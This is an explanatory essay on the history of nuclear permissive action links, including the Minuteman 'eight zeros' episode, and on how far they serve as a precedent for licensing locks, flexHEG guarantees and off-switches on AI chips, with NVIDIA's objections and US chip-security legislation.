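# Nuclear permissive action links as a precedent for locks on AI chips

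## What permissive action links are and how they were adopted

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside or attached to a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. The United States developed PALs in the early 1960s, mainly because it had only loose control over the nuclear weapons it had placed with allied forces in Europe. Some AI governance researchers now cite PALs as a precedent for locks in AI chips, which would let a chip run, or run certain workloads, only with permission.

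### Weapons on allied runways

By the late 1950s NATO, the Western military alliance, counted on American nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion of Europe, and allied aircraft and missiles were to carry many of them. Under the arrangement for one missile in Turkey, Turkish forces would own the missile and the United States would keep custody of the warhead (National Security Archive, 2019). Custody means physical possession of a weapon. It is separate from authority, which is the right and the means to permit the weapon's use. In the American system, only the president can order nuclear use, a rule that *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces to a 1948 National Security Council paper.

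American custody of the weapons was weak at the alert airfields, where aircraft that had to take off within five minutes stood ready with their weapons already attached. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records how Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described one such site to the former secretary of state Dean Acheson in February 1961. Two armed aircraft stood inside a fence with four guards outside it. One American officer sat near a telephone in the pilots' ready room. A single American serviceman inside the fence had custody of both weapons, and only he stood in the way if the pilots chose to leave. Wiesner concluded that the US military had been operating illegally. Marvin Stern, a Defense Department official at the same meeting, also had little faith in the existing "two key" arrangements,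 because a congressman had found the American key hanging on a control-room wall.

Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, inspected NATO bases in November and December 1960, with the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew as a consultant. According to a much-repeated story from the trip, a young sentry at a German airfield said he would shoot the pilot if an aircraft tried to leave without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

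At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), Chet Holifield, the committee's chairman, explained what had alarmed the inspectors. He told General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that for practical purposes the allies had the weapons and the United States had "just a token custody". He feared espionage and sabotage in countries with unstable governments, as well as a "Colonel's Revolt". Turkey had had a military coup in 1960. According to the National Security Archive, the committee's staff claimed that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, twice came close to ordering all the weapons out of the country during the coup, but Norstad denied this.

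Agnew proposed an electronic lock with a master control held by the Americans. A Los Alamos memo of January 1961 described the design. Engineers would place a small coded receiver deep in the weapon and run a cable from it to a socket that the crew could reach. The receiver would keep the arming circuits disconnected until the right signal came through the socket. The code could be reset, and anyone trying to bypass the device would first have to take the weapon apart.

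### Kennedy's order of June 1962

The Berlin crisis of 1961 made the question somewhat more urgent. On 31 August Kennedy asked for stronger control over nuclear weapons in Europe, and the resulting military study found the safeguards on weapons in American hands adequate but recommended further steps to prevent seizure, according to a National Security Archive briefing that OpEdNews reposted.

Wiesner then reviewed what the available hardware could do. His memo of 29 May 1962 accompanies Kennedy's order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), and it is unusually clear about what a lock might be for. Wiesner listed four objectives, in rising order of technical difficulty:

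1. to guard against a single "psychotic" individual;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
4. to make sure that an organised group or a foreign power could not use a weapon it had seized.

Existing measures at least partly met the first objective. The fourth could not be met until someone developed a weapon that would destroy itself when an intruder tried to bypass the lock. Wiesner thought the available equipment would give "probably decisive" protection against disturbed individuals and would deter unauthorised use by troops who held the weapons, but he did not claim that it would defeat a capable thief.

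He also offered five programmes of increasing breadth. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and was to be completed in June 1963. The widest covered every nuclear weapon assigned to allied forces and every American weapon committed to NATO in Europe, including those on carrier aircraft in European waters, and was to be completed in August 1964. Kennedy chose the widest. On 6 June 1962 he signed National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), which committed the government to buy locks for weapons in NATO commands "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces" and started urgent research on more advanced devices. The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million.

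Wiesner's plan was easier to accept because commanders could keep the code at any level of command they liked. In an emergency they could release it to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would then be as ready to use, and as loosely controlled, as it had been without the lock. How strictly a PAL restricts the people handling a weapon therefore depends as much on who has the code as on the hardware.

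The committee that had pressed for the locks thought Kennedy had gone too far. Holifield wanted them where foreigners might get at the weapons, and objected to putting them on American ships, where they might delay a launch for no gain. Lemnitzer agreed, and warned the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that a hurried device could leave American forces "disarmed in effect" if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that had the code. He had some reason to worry about communications, since the inspectors had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris.

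### How the lock works

In outline, a PAL consists of a switch buried inside the weapon and a code kept elsewhere. A person who has the weapon but not the code cannot use it.

An intruder can try to guess the code or bypass the lock. Later PALs limit the number of guesses. Bypassing was harder to prevent. From 1961, scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, worked on making the weapon disable itself when someone interfered with the lock, and by 1964 they had shown that this worked. In later designs that use this approach, too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass leaves the weapon inoperable until the weapons plant reassembles it.

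The locks changed a good deal over two decades:

| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits at first, later four or five | Later versions let two people each know half the code |
| CAT A | Four digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; the crew plugs in a portable device |
| CAT B | Four digits | For bombs; can work from the cockpit; crews can check and change the code |
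| CAT C | Six digits | Disables the weapon after too many wrong codes; possibly a late CAT B |
| CAT D | Six digits, several codes | One code can unlock a whole group of weapons; other codes serve for training or disablement |
| CAT F | Twelve digits | Similar to CAT D, and at least partly electronic |

Working from public documents and without a security clearance, Bellovin (2004) concluded in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* that an expert could have bypassed early permissive action links with difficulty, and that the CAT F model appears impossible to bypass. Outsiders cannot check this because the details are secret. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) makes the more modest claim that coded devices of this kind "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts.

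### What a PAL is not

Popular accounts tend to conflate several kinds of protection. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines "use control" as all the design features and procedures that allow authorised use of a weapon and guard against deliberate unauthorised use. The permissive action link (PAL) is one of these.

The two-person rule is a procedure that requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule fails if the two conspire, but a PAL is still an obstacle to them if neither has the code.

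Strategic missiles and bombers have coded switch systems, which lock the means of delivery. The crew of a land-based missile cannot launch it without a code from outside, and bomber crews need one before they can use their bombs or cruise missiles. An aircraft can have a coded switch and also carry weapons with PALs. When B-1 bombers stood on alert, ground crews unlocked the PALs in the weapons before take-off, but the aircrew still needed a separate authorisation code to use them. The codes on the card that the president carries show that an order comes from the president, but they do not unlock any weapon.

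Accident safety is separate from the protection that PALs give against deliberate misuse. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and as one of its weapons fell, the lanyards that would normally pull free at release moved some of the safety devices into the armed position. Designers guard against accidental detonation by shielding the firing system from stray electricity and admitting only a signal that lightning or fire is very unlikely to imitate. American weapons must meet a standard of less than one chance in a million of a premature nuclear detonation in each credible accident. Bellovin points out that the pattern of this signal is unclassified. Secrecy would not make an accident less likely to produce it, but a PAL code must be secret because it has to stop a person who could otherwise look it up.

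### A slow and uneven adoption

Many officers disliked the locks. Bellovin writes that they resented the suggestion that the country could not trust its own military, and feared that the locks would make weapons less reliable. The Joint Chiefs had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. The name was also contentious. Early versions included "Prohibited Action Link" and "Prescribed Action Link", and officials settled on "permissive" partly because it sounded less restrictive. The generals finally accepted the locks because the locks let them move weapons close to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

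In March 1963 the government gave the programme the highest national priority, according to the President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, but it still ran far past Wiesner's date of August 1964. In 1974, Turkey invaded Cyprus and came close to war with Greece, a fellow NATO member. The secretary of defense then learned that many tactical weapons in the region had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. Accounts of this episode differ, and Bellovin also mentions an apparent standoff over American weapons between the army and the air force of one of the two countries. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, assured his British counterpart in July 1974 that the nuclear weapons in Greece and Turkey "had been secured", which could mean that they had been guarded, removed or locked.

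Installation took about two more years and finished around 1976, fourteen years after Kennedy's order. But in 1981 about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still used mechanical combination locks, the type Wiesner had proposed for some of them as an interim measure.

The Navy mostly did not use PALs. Its weapons at sea ran little risk of capture and were not in the custody of foreign forces, as Holifield argued in 1962. Submerged submarines can also be very hard to reach. Bellovin puts the rate of one radio link at one bit per minute. A lock that needs a code from headquarters endangers readiness if the code may not arrive. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required several keys and most of the crew, and it activated PALs only on certain weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, when they came ashore. By 1997 submarine missiles also had a use control system, apparently closer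 to the coded switches on bombers than to a PAL.

### The code of eight zeros

The best-known story about nuclear locks concerns a coded switch system for the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, rather than a PAL inside a warhead. NSAM 160 did not cover these missiles, which stood in silos in the United States. In August 1963 officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before making a decision about them, according to a summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

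Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, later became a prominent critic of nuclear command arrangements. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he wrote that the Air Force had installed the locks but that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had quietly set them all to 00000000. The launch checklist required crews to confirm that every digit was still zero. Robert McNamara, who as secretary of defense had believed the locks were protecting the force, was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him.

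The Air Force denied the story. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about it, the military replied that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). The blog Commonplace Facts (2020) says the reply also described a launch procedure that depended on codes not stored in the control centres.

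Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. A technical manual in force in June 1973 lists 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches, and its launch checklist has the crew turn the enabling switch with no step for entering any other code. The revised manual of March 1978 adds that step. Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 attributes the change to new panels that would remove the enabling code from the launch control centre, after which crews would receive it with the launch order.

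This evidence is hard to reconcile with the denial. It also suggests that where the code was kept matters more than what it was. If the crew already had the code in the room, a random number would have restrained them no more than all zeros.

The motives are less certain. Blair thought that Strategic Air Command worried more about a lock blocking a wartime order than about an unauthorised launch, and the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, quoted by Commonplace Facts, broadly agreed. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, a November message to a cryptography mailing list, added that senior generals considered Kennedy too young, too inexperienced and too liberal. They took his order as a sign that he distrusted them, although it actually arose from worries about host countries and about enemy forces overrunning the bases. On the missiles at home, by contrast, the coded switches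 were meant to restrain Americans, namely the junior officers at the launch controls. A rule already required two people to turn separate keys almost together, but crews had found a way for one person to do it alone.

Bellovin credits Blair with the introduction of real codes in 1977, since Blair had pressed the Air Force and Congress about the danger of terrorists seizing a launch centre. The official history that Blair quotes gives a different reason. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, each working more shifts, and planned to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. This weakened the two-person rule, and the new panels were meant to compensate. Blair's campaign may have helped, but the documents he cites support the staffing explanation more directly.

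### Offers to other nuclear powers

The United States kept the details of PALs secret from the public but offered them to other nuclear powers to help them better control their own weapons. The risk was fairly small because a state that already has nuclear weapons, unlike a terrorist group, would gain little from learning how to use a stolen one.

In 1971 the United States offered permissive action link technology to the Soviet Union, which turned it down. The Soviets preferred to rely on "people watching people who watched still other people", a phrase Bellovin quotes, and divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer. A former Soviet general has implied that the country also had some kind of technical locks at some point. China asked the United States for the technology in the 1990s.

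## The case for treating them as a precedent for AI chips

Few writers have argued at any length that permissive action links (PALs) are a precedent for locks on AI chips. The most explicit statement is one paragraph in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how governments might use control of computing power to govern AI. The survey starts from the observation that chips are easier to control than the other things AI depends on. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects, the most capable AI systems need thousands of them, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

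### The proposal that cites PALs

The paragraph on PALs supports multiparty control, in which chips would not start a large training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, until several parties had signed the job cryptographically. A cryptographic signature is a number that only the holder of a secret "private key" can produce, but that anyone with the matching "public key" can check. Regulators, independent auditors or an international body might hold the private keys, and each could veto a run by declining to sign.

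Sastry and colleagues concede that multiparty control may look drastic when governments barely regulate AI research. They answer that nuclear weapons "use similar mechanisms", namely PALs, which they describe as requiring several authorised people to unlock a weapon. But they call multiparty control a "future-oriented, speculative proposal" that only extreme scenarios may justify.

Their description of PALs is somewhat inaccurate. One person with the right code can unlock a PAL. The requirement for more than one person comes from the separate two-person rule. Some mechanical combination locks did split the code between two people, but PALs don't require this, and only the president held the authority behind the code.

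NATO had a kind of multiparty control. An allied crew had the aircraft or missile and the Americans controlled the warhead, so in principle neither government could use the weapon without the other. PALs made American control much firmer. This offers some support for multiparty control of AI chips, but the two governments were military allies, and the lock enforced only American consent.

PALs show more directly that a government can hand over a device, or lose it, and still withhold the means of making it work. The closest match in the AI proposals is the operating licence, a renewable cryptographic permission without which a chip stops working or loses performance. Sastry and colleagues describe one under the heading of remote enforcement, just before they discuss PALs. A small co-processor on the chip would hold a signed certificate, a regulator would renew it periodically, and the chip's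 producer could handle the administration. They do not mention PALs in that passage, although the comparison fits better there. They also suggest building multiparty control in much the same way, with more signatures, so the nuclear precedent mostly supports the licensing mechanism on which multiparty control would be based.

### The operating licence

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers the operating licence in more detail. They use "on-chip governance" to mean secure mechanisms, built into chips or associated hardware, that can verify or limit how people use the chips. Their main proposal is to put a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware (the low-level software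 that runs the device) and, where the rules required it, a current licence for that particular chip. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from operating.

Much of this technology already exists in commercial products. Mechanisms on the iPhone's chips keep unauthorised applications off the phone, and Google can check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Some companies sell hardware that needs a licence to run. However, these products do not usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, which CNAS treats as the main technical problem. It estimates that leading firms could solve this problem with as little as 18 months of technical work, or as much as four years.

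CNAS suggests a staged approach. Chip companies could first add an early form of licence to the firmware of chips already bound for countries where smuggling is likely. Next would come tamper-evident hardware, which shows when someone has interfered with it and so helps where inspectors can visit. Tamper-proof hardware, meant to block interference, would come last and reduce the need for inspections. The PAL programme also began with a stopgap, the mechanical combination lock, which was still common in Europe nearly two decades later, so a firmware licence could easily last longer than its designers intend.

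The two cases have a similar political logic, although CNAS does not make the comparison in its summary of the report. PALs let the United States station its weapons on allied runways while keeping them locked. The American government has relied mainly on export controls for AI chips, which restrict who may buy a chip but have no effect on it after the sale. CNAS argues that these controls must be very broad to work, which hurts American firms and alienates partner countries, and that smugglers get around them anyway. If a chip needed a licence to run, the government could more safely let more of them go abroad.

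The people who have to install the locks could also have a reason to want them. American generals came to accept PALs because locked weapons could be deployed closer to the front. CNAS proposes a comparable bargain, in which the Commerce Department would promise better access to export markets to chip companies that built in the security features. Probably the strongest practical lesson that advocates of chip locks can take from PALs is that a lock may be easier to sell as a way to deploy something more widely than as a restriction.

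Both kinds of lock can also be applied more or less strictly. Commanders could hold a PAL code tightly or release it in an emergency. CNAS similarly suggests that once chips have the security features, governments could leave the licence requirement off, or make it very loose, and tighten it if the risks from AI grew.

### A chip that checks its own rules

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The researcher David Dalrymple conceived it, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of it. The first part is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). The second, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers engineering, and the third, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne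 and Petrie, 2025), covers international agreements.

None of these engineers relies on PALs as a precedent. The CNAS summary does not mention them, and neither do the first two flexHEG papers or the main text of the third, which draws instead on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international nuclear inspections. Petrie and Aarne borrow the seals and cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. The similarities between PALs and these designs are therefore inferred from how the devices work, and the designers do not claim them.

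A flexHEG starts with a tamper-proof enclosure, in which the manufacturer would seal the AI chip, its memory and a second processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest running a fine conducting mesh through the wall, so that a sensor can detect a break by the change in the mesh's electrical resistance. A battery would keep the sensors working if someone cut the power. The enclosure also has to let heat out, which is difficult because a single leading chip can give off 1,200 watts.

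The second processor, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, check them against a set of rules, and block a computation that breaks the rules. Its design would be open so that countries that distrust each other could all inspect it.

One such rule might cap the total amount of computation that goes into a model. That total is hard to count because many chips work on the same model and pass results back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, chip A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000, counting its own operations twice. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each guarantee processor keep a separate entry for every chip that contributed and send the list with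 the data. Chip A then has an entry of 2,000 for itself and one of 1,000 for chip B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000.

A PAL checks the code but cannot check what the weapon will be used for, whereas a flexHEG's guarantee processor could allow one computation and block another on the same chip. The owner could also set up a flexHEG only to produce trustworthy reports about what the chip had done, without the power to stop anything. PALs are not a precedent for that setup because it is not a lock.

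The rules would need to change as AI changed, so the guarantee processor has to accept updates, but only from the right people. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the device stores the public keys of *n* approvers and installs an update if it carries valid signatures from at least *k* different approvers. Owners might skip an update that restricted them, so each update could expire after, for example, three months, and the guarantee processor would then block the chip until the owner installed a newer one. A licence could also specify the oldest version of the rules it would work with.

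The approvers could be states. Aarne and Petrie sketch an arrangement in which every approver must sign a change to the rules, but a smaller number can extend the existing rules. This prevents one government from shutting down everybody's chips by holding up an update. The same method works for licences, and a flexHEG could require several states to approve each very large training run.

"Multiparty control" can mean arrangements with nearly opposite effects, depending on how many states must sign a chip's licence. If *k* out of *n* states must sign, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block the licence by refusing. With five states and five required signatures, any one state can stop the chip. If only one signature is required, all five must refuse. Aarne and Petrie consider both extremes. Requiring every signature gives each bloc a veto over the others' AI development, while requiring only one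 protects owners from a single hostile government.

The last component is the tamper response. If the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secrets, including the private key it uses to sign reports. It can also destroy the AI chip, for instance by blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses on it. This is close to the self-disabling weapon that Livermore's scientists worked on in the early 1960s.

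Petrie and colleagues propose making the tamper response self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Only a physical attack on the device would lead to permanent destruction. Whoever controls the licences could still stop a chip from a distance by declining to renew, but the owner could start it again with a new licence.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Petrie and Aarne guess that designers would need one to four years to build the hardware into all the leading chips. Older chips would then remain useful for advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. On these estimates, flexHEG chips would displace the rest 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers began serious work. The United States needed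 about fourteen years to fit its weapons in Europe with locks of some kind, and longer to replace the stopgap mechanical ones, even though it had far fewer devices and a single government ran the programme.

### A licence that runs out

James Petrie, who worked on all three flexHEG papers, has also designed a simpler lock that is closer to a PAL. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a lock that checks only whether the chip has permission to run, not what it is computing. A regulator cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet, so Petrie uses a dead-man's switch, which shuts the chip down unless permission keeps arriving.

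The switch consists of thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, scattered through the chip. Each controls some simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. For one block, the cycle goes like this, assuming for illustration that a licence is worth a million operations:

1. The chip powers on. The block's usage allowance is zero, so the operation it controls does not work.
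2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. The chip sends the nonce out, probably through its owner, to whoever has the power to authorise it.
3. The authoriser signs the nonce with a private key and returns the result, which is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key wired permanently into the circuit. If the licence is valid for that nonce, the allowance rises from zero to one million.
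5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block halts the operation again, unless a new licence has arrived in the meantime.

The nonce prevents an owner from saving a licence and using it again. Nonces in this design are 128 bits long, and even after 36 trillion licences the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 1 in 10²⁵. Licences can arrive by any route, including a hand-carried storage device, so the chip does not need an internet connection.

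Ten thousand blocks would need about 0.5% as many transistors as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, contains. The largest part of a block is the circuitry for checking signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, compared with the H100's 80 billion. This estimate doesn't cover the design work, which Petrie expects the blocks to complicate.

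The large number of blocks is meant to make a bypass impractical. To use a stolen chip, a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. The Los Alamos design of 1961 relied on a similar idea by putting the coded receiver deep inside the weapon. Either approach might not stop a determined government.

The chip design improves on the nuclear one in one respect. A conventional code stays the same until someone changes it, so people can write it down, share it, or set it to eight zeros, as Strategic Air Command did. An operator who found the chip lock a nuisance could not quietly bypass it in the same way, because a licence for one nonce is useless for the next and the chip contains no secret to copy, only a public key for checking signatures. The authoriser could still defeat the lock by issuing enormous allowances or giving the operator the private key,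 so the lesson about where the code is kept applies to the signing key.

The table below sets the main features of PALs beside their nearest counterparts in the chip proposals.

| PAL feature | Chip counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Possession does not allow use without a code | Operating licence | The licence runs out and needs renewal |
| Commanders choose who keeps the code | A company, regulator or group of states keeps the signing key | With nonces, each licence works only once |
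| Switch deep inside the weapon | Security module, or thousands of security blocks | The blocks multiply the number of locks to defeat |
| Some types disable the weapon after tampering | FlexHEG tamper response | Nobody can trigger the chip's response remotely |
| Two people can each know half the code on some mechanical locks | Multiparty control | Each party has authority of its own and may be able to veto |
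| None | Guarantee processor | It can allow some computations and block others |

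## Why AI chips may be a different case

A lock on AI chips could copy every mechanism in a PAL and still have quite different effects, because AI chips have different owners and do a different job. Critics of chip locks have rarely made this argument by comparing chips with nuclear weapons, and have written about security, consent and the abuse of power. The best-known attack is *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025 by NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips. It never mentions PALs and compares chip locks with a failed encryption chip. The contrasts with nuclear weapons in this section are therefore mostly inferences from the histories of the two technologies.

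### Who owns the locked device

The United States put locks on its own nuclear weapons. An ally might own the missile, but the warhead remained American, and Kennedy could order US forces to accept the locks. The generals complained and the programme ran late, but the generals had no other supplier of warheads.

Chip companies and their customers have more room to resist. A customer buys the chip outright and may be able to buy a rival's instead, and a manufacturer can lobby. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, at a December 2026 hearing, accused NVIDIA of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to fight an earlier bill of his. That bill concerned exports, but NVIDIA could also lobby against a law requiring locks.

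NVIDIA makes its own version of the ownership objection. It compares a hardwired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It accepts features for finding a lost phone or wiping it remotely, because those are optional software that the user controls. A PAL would pass this test because the government that controls the lock also owns the weapon, and the people it restrains are only custodians, whereas an operating licence restrains the chip's owner.

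One answer is that owners can agree to a lock when they buy. CNAS proposes licences that everyone knows about, and many people already own phones that block unauthorised applications. A buyer who could not otherwise get an advanced chip might well prefer a locked one to none. The difference also shrinks if a cloud company rents out computing power instead of selling chips. The company keeps the hardware and can cut off a customer, which is closer to the American position in NATO than a sale is.

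Agreement is harder to reach when the buyer's government is suspicious of the seller's. In the summer of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA executives over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip that Washington had recently cleared for export to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The regulator also cited "remote shutdown" technology. NVIDIA denied, in both Chinese and English, that its chips had any hidden controls.

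FlexHEG's open design and shared rule-setting are meant to address this distrust. An open lock might reassure a foreign government more than a company's word that no lock exists. But a published design does not prove that the delivered chips follow it, so the buyer would also need some way to check the chips or the factory. Allied governments in the 1960s had much less reason to ask for such checks because they relied on American protection anyway.

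### A device in constant use

Keeping a nuclear weapon locked has almost no effect on an ordinary day, because the weapon normally sits unused. A data-centre chip, however, is worth its price only while it is running, so a licence that needs renewal affects ordinary work all the time. NVIDIA does not draw this contrast with weapons, but it does list civilian products and systems that contain its processors: MRI machines, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems, television broadcasting, casino machines and game consoles.

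Most of that list falls outside the serious proposals, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. CNAS would put its security module on high-performance data-centre AI chips, and Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing and non-AI computing from any controls. Casino machines would therefore be unaffected, but supercomputers and large medical research projects might not be, and even the biggest AI data centres spend most of their time on harmless jobs.

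Identifying which uses to stop is a harder problem. If a crew tries to arm a weapon without an order, the attempt is unauthorised whatever the crew's reasons, and the lock only has to check a code. A chip's lawful owner may train a medical model one week and a dangerous one the next, on the same machines. An ordinary operating licence does not distinguish between these uses, so refusing it stops both.

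The guarantee processor in a flexHEG could be more selective, but it would make errors. Suppose one job in 100,000 is dangerous, and a check catches it but also wrongly stops one harmless job in 1,000. The check would then stop about 100 harmless jobs for each dangerous one. A rule that caps the total computation in a training run would probably do better, because the processor could count operations instead of judging intentions, and few jobs come near a high cap. However, the size of a run is only a rough guide to its danger.

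Chips are easier to lock than warheads in two respects. A single stolen warhead could kill a great many people, so a PAL has to work on every weapon. The most capable AI systems need thousands of chips, so a lock that failed on a few of them could still be effective. Mistakes are also easier to correct. If an authority wrongly refuses a licence, it can issue one the next day, though some work will be lost. General Lemnitzer feared in 1962 that a lock would not open during a war, when there might be no time to correct the mistake.

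### Power over an economy

If a US president withheld a PAL code from an ally, the ally would be denied a weapon, but its hospitals and banks would keep running. If they came to depend on AI chips that needed an American licence, refusing that licence could disrupt them all. Washington might also be more tempted to use this power, since it could threaten to withhold licences in an ordinary trade dispute.

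The United States can already refuse to sell new chips, but the chips a country has bought keep running. A licence would extend American influence to those chips. Congress has shown some interest in this sort of leverage. According to Faisal, the MATCH Act, one of three export bills close to passage in December 2026, would require companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML to get American permission to service restricted chipmaking machines in China. Those machines are already sold and installed, but their owners still need the manufacturer to service them.

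Sastry and colleagues cite PALs in support of multiparty control, but they also warn that badly designed controls on computing power could harm privacy and the economy and centralise power, and that those who hold a veto could abuse it. The nuclear precedent gives little reassurance about these risks. The president alone could already order nuclear use when engineers designed PALs, so the locks enforced an existing authority. Nobody has a recognised right to decide which computations the world's data centres may run, so anyone introducing chip locks would have to create that authority as well as enforce it.

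The best reply is the flexHEG arrangement that requires every approver's signature only for changes to the rules. If any two of five states could extend the existing rules, four would have to refuse before the chips stopped, so neither the United States nor China could switch off another country's data centres alone. Two friendly states could keep each other's chips running, but they could not loosen the rules. But the rules would also be very hard to tighten, even after an alarming discovery, because any one of the five could block the change.

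This reply applies only to locks with several approvers. If a single government or manufacturer issues the licences, as could happen under the nearer-term proposals, a foreign customer still depends on that issuer's goodwill. Advocates cannot fairly defend an American licence by pointing to the safeguards in an international one. A country worried about American leverage would care more about who holds the signing keys than about how well the lock was built.

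### NVIDIA and the Clipper chip

NVIDIA thinks the right precedent is the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, introduced in 1993. Clipper was meant to give users strong encryption while still letting the government decrypt their messages through key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in Clipper, and NVIDIA argues that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

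NVIDIA concludes from this that any built-in control is a vulnerability and should be removed, as governments and industry tried to do after researchers found the processor flaws known as Spectre and Meltdown. Good security, in the company's view, uses several layers of protection so that no single failure brings down the system. It says a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because it would create a single point from which an attacker could stop everything.

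Clipper is arguably a better guide to the politics than PALs, because it was a government control inside a commercial product and customers had to trust it. The technical match is weaker. Someone who stole Clipper's escrowed keys could read private messages. Someone who stole the signing key for an operating licence could run chips that were supposed to stay locked, but the theft would not expose the owner's data or shut down anyone's chips. To cause a shutdown, an attacker would have to block the issue or delivery of licences, or break into the system that updates the chips. These are real weaknesses. PALs carried a similar risk, since the codes might not arrive in a war, and the government accepted it because it feared misuse of the weapons more.

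CNAS had already rejected some of what NVIDIA attacks. In its 2024 report, CNAS argued that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure back doors, and proposed privacy-preserving checks and licences for data-centre chips. NVIDIA's statement treats two objections as one, the first to controls that disable a chip "without user knowledge and consent" and the second to any hardwired control the user cannot switch off. A licence disclosed to the user avoids the first objection but not the second, because a lock that the owner could switch off would be useless.

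NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to be emphatic, because it published the statement about a week after Chinese regulators summoned its executives, when it was hoping to sell the H20 in China. Its point about single failures still deserves an answer, and the designs with several approvers partly address it.

### Locating a chip and stopping it

American policy in late 2026 is mostly about locating chips. Officials can use a location check to learn that a chip has left its permitted location, and can then investigate or refuse further sales, but the chip keeps working. A PAL prevents a thief from arming a weapon but does not report where the weapon is. "Geofencing" combines the two by making a chip stop working outside a permitted area.

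The usual technical method for locating a chip relies on signal travel time. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip answers, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip can be at most about 200 kilometres away if the round trip takes two milliseconds. An owner can add delay to make the chip seem more distant but cannot make the signal travel faster. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would be enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in mainland China, but not one in Singapore from one in the Malaysian city across the strait.

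The main legislation is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises a Senate version that would require exported chips to have built-in location verification within 180 days. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers.

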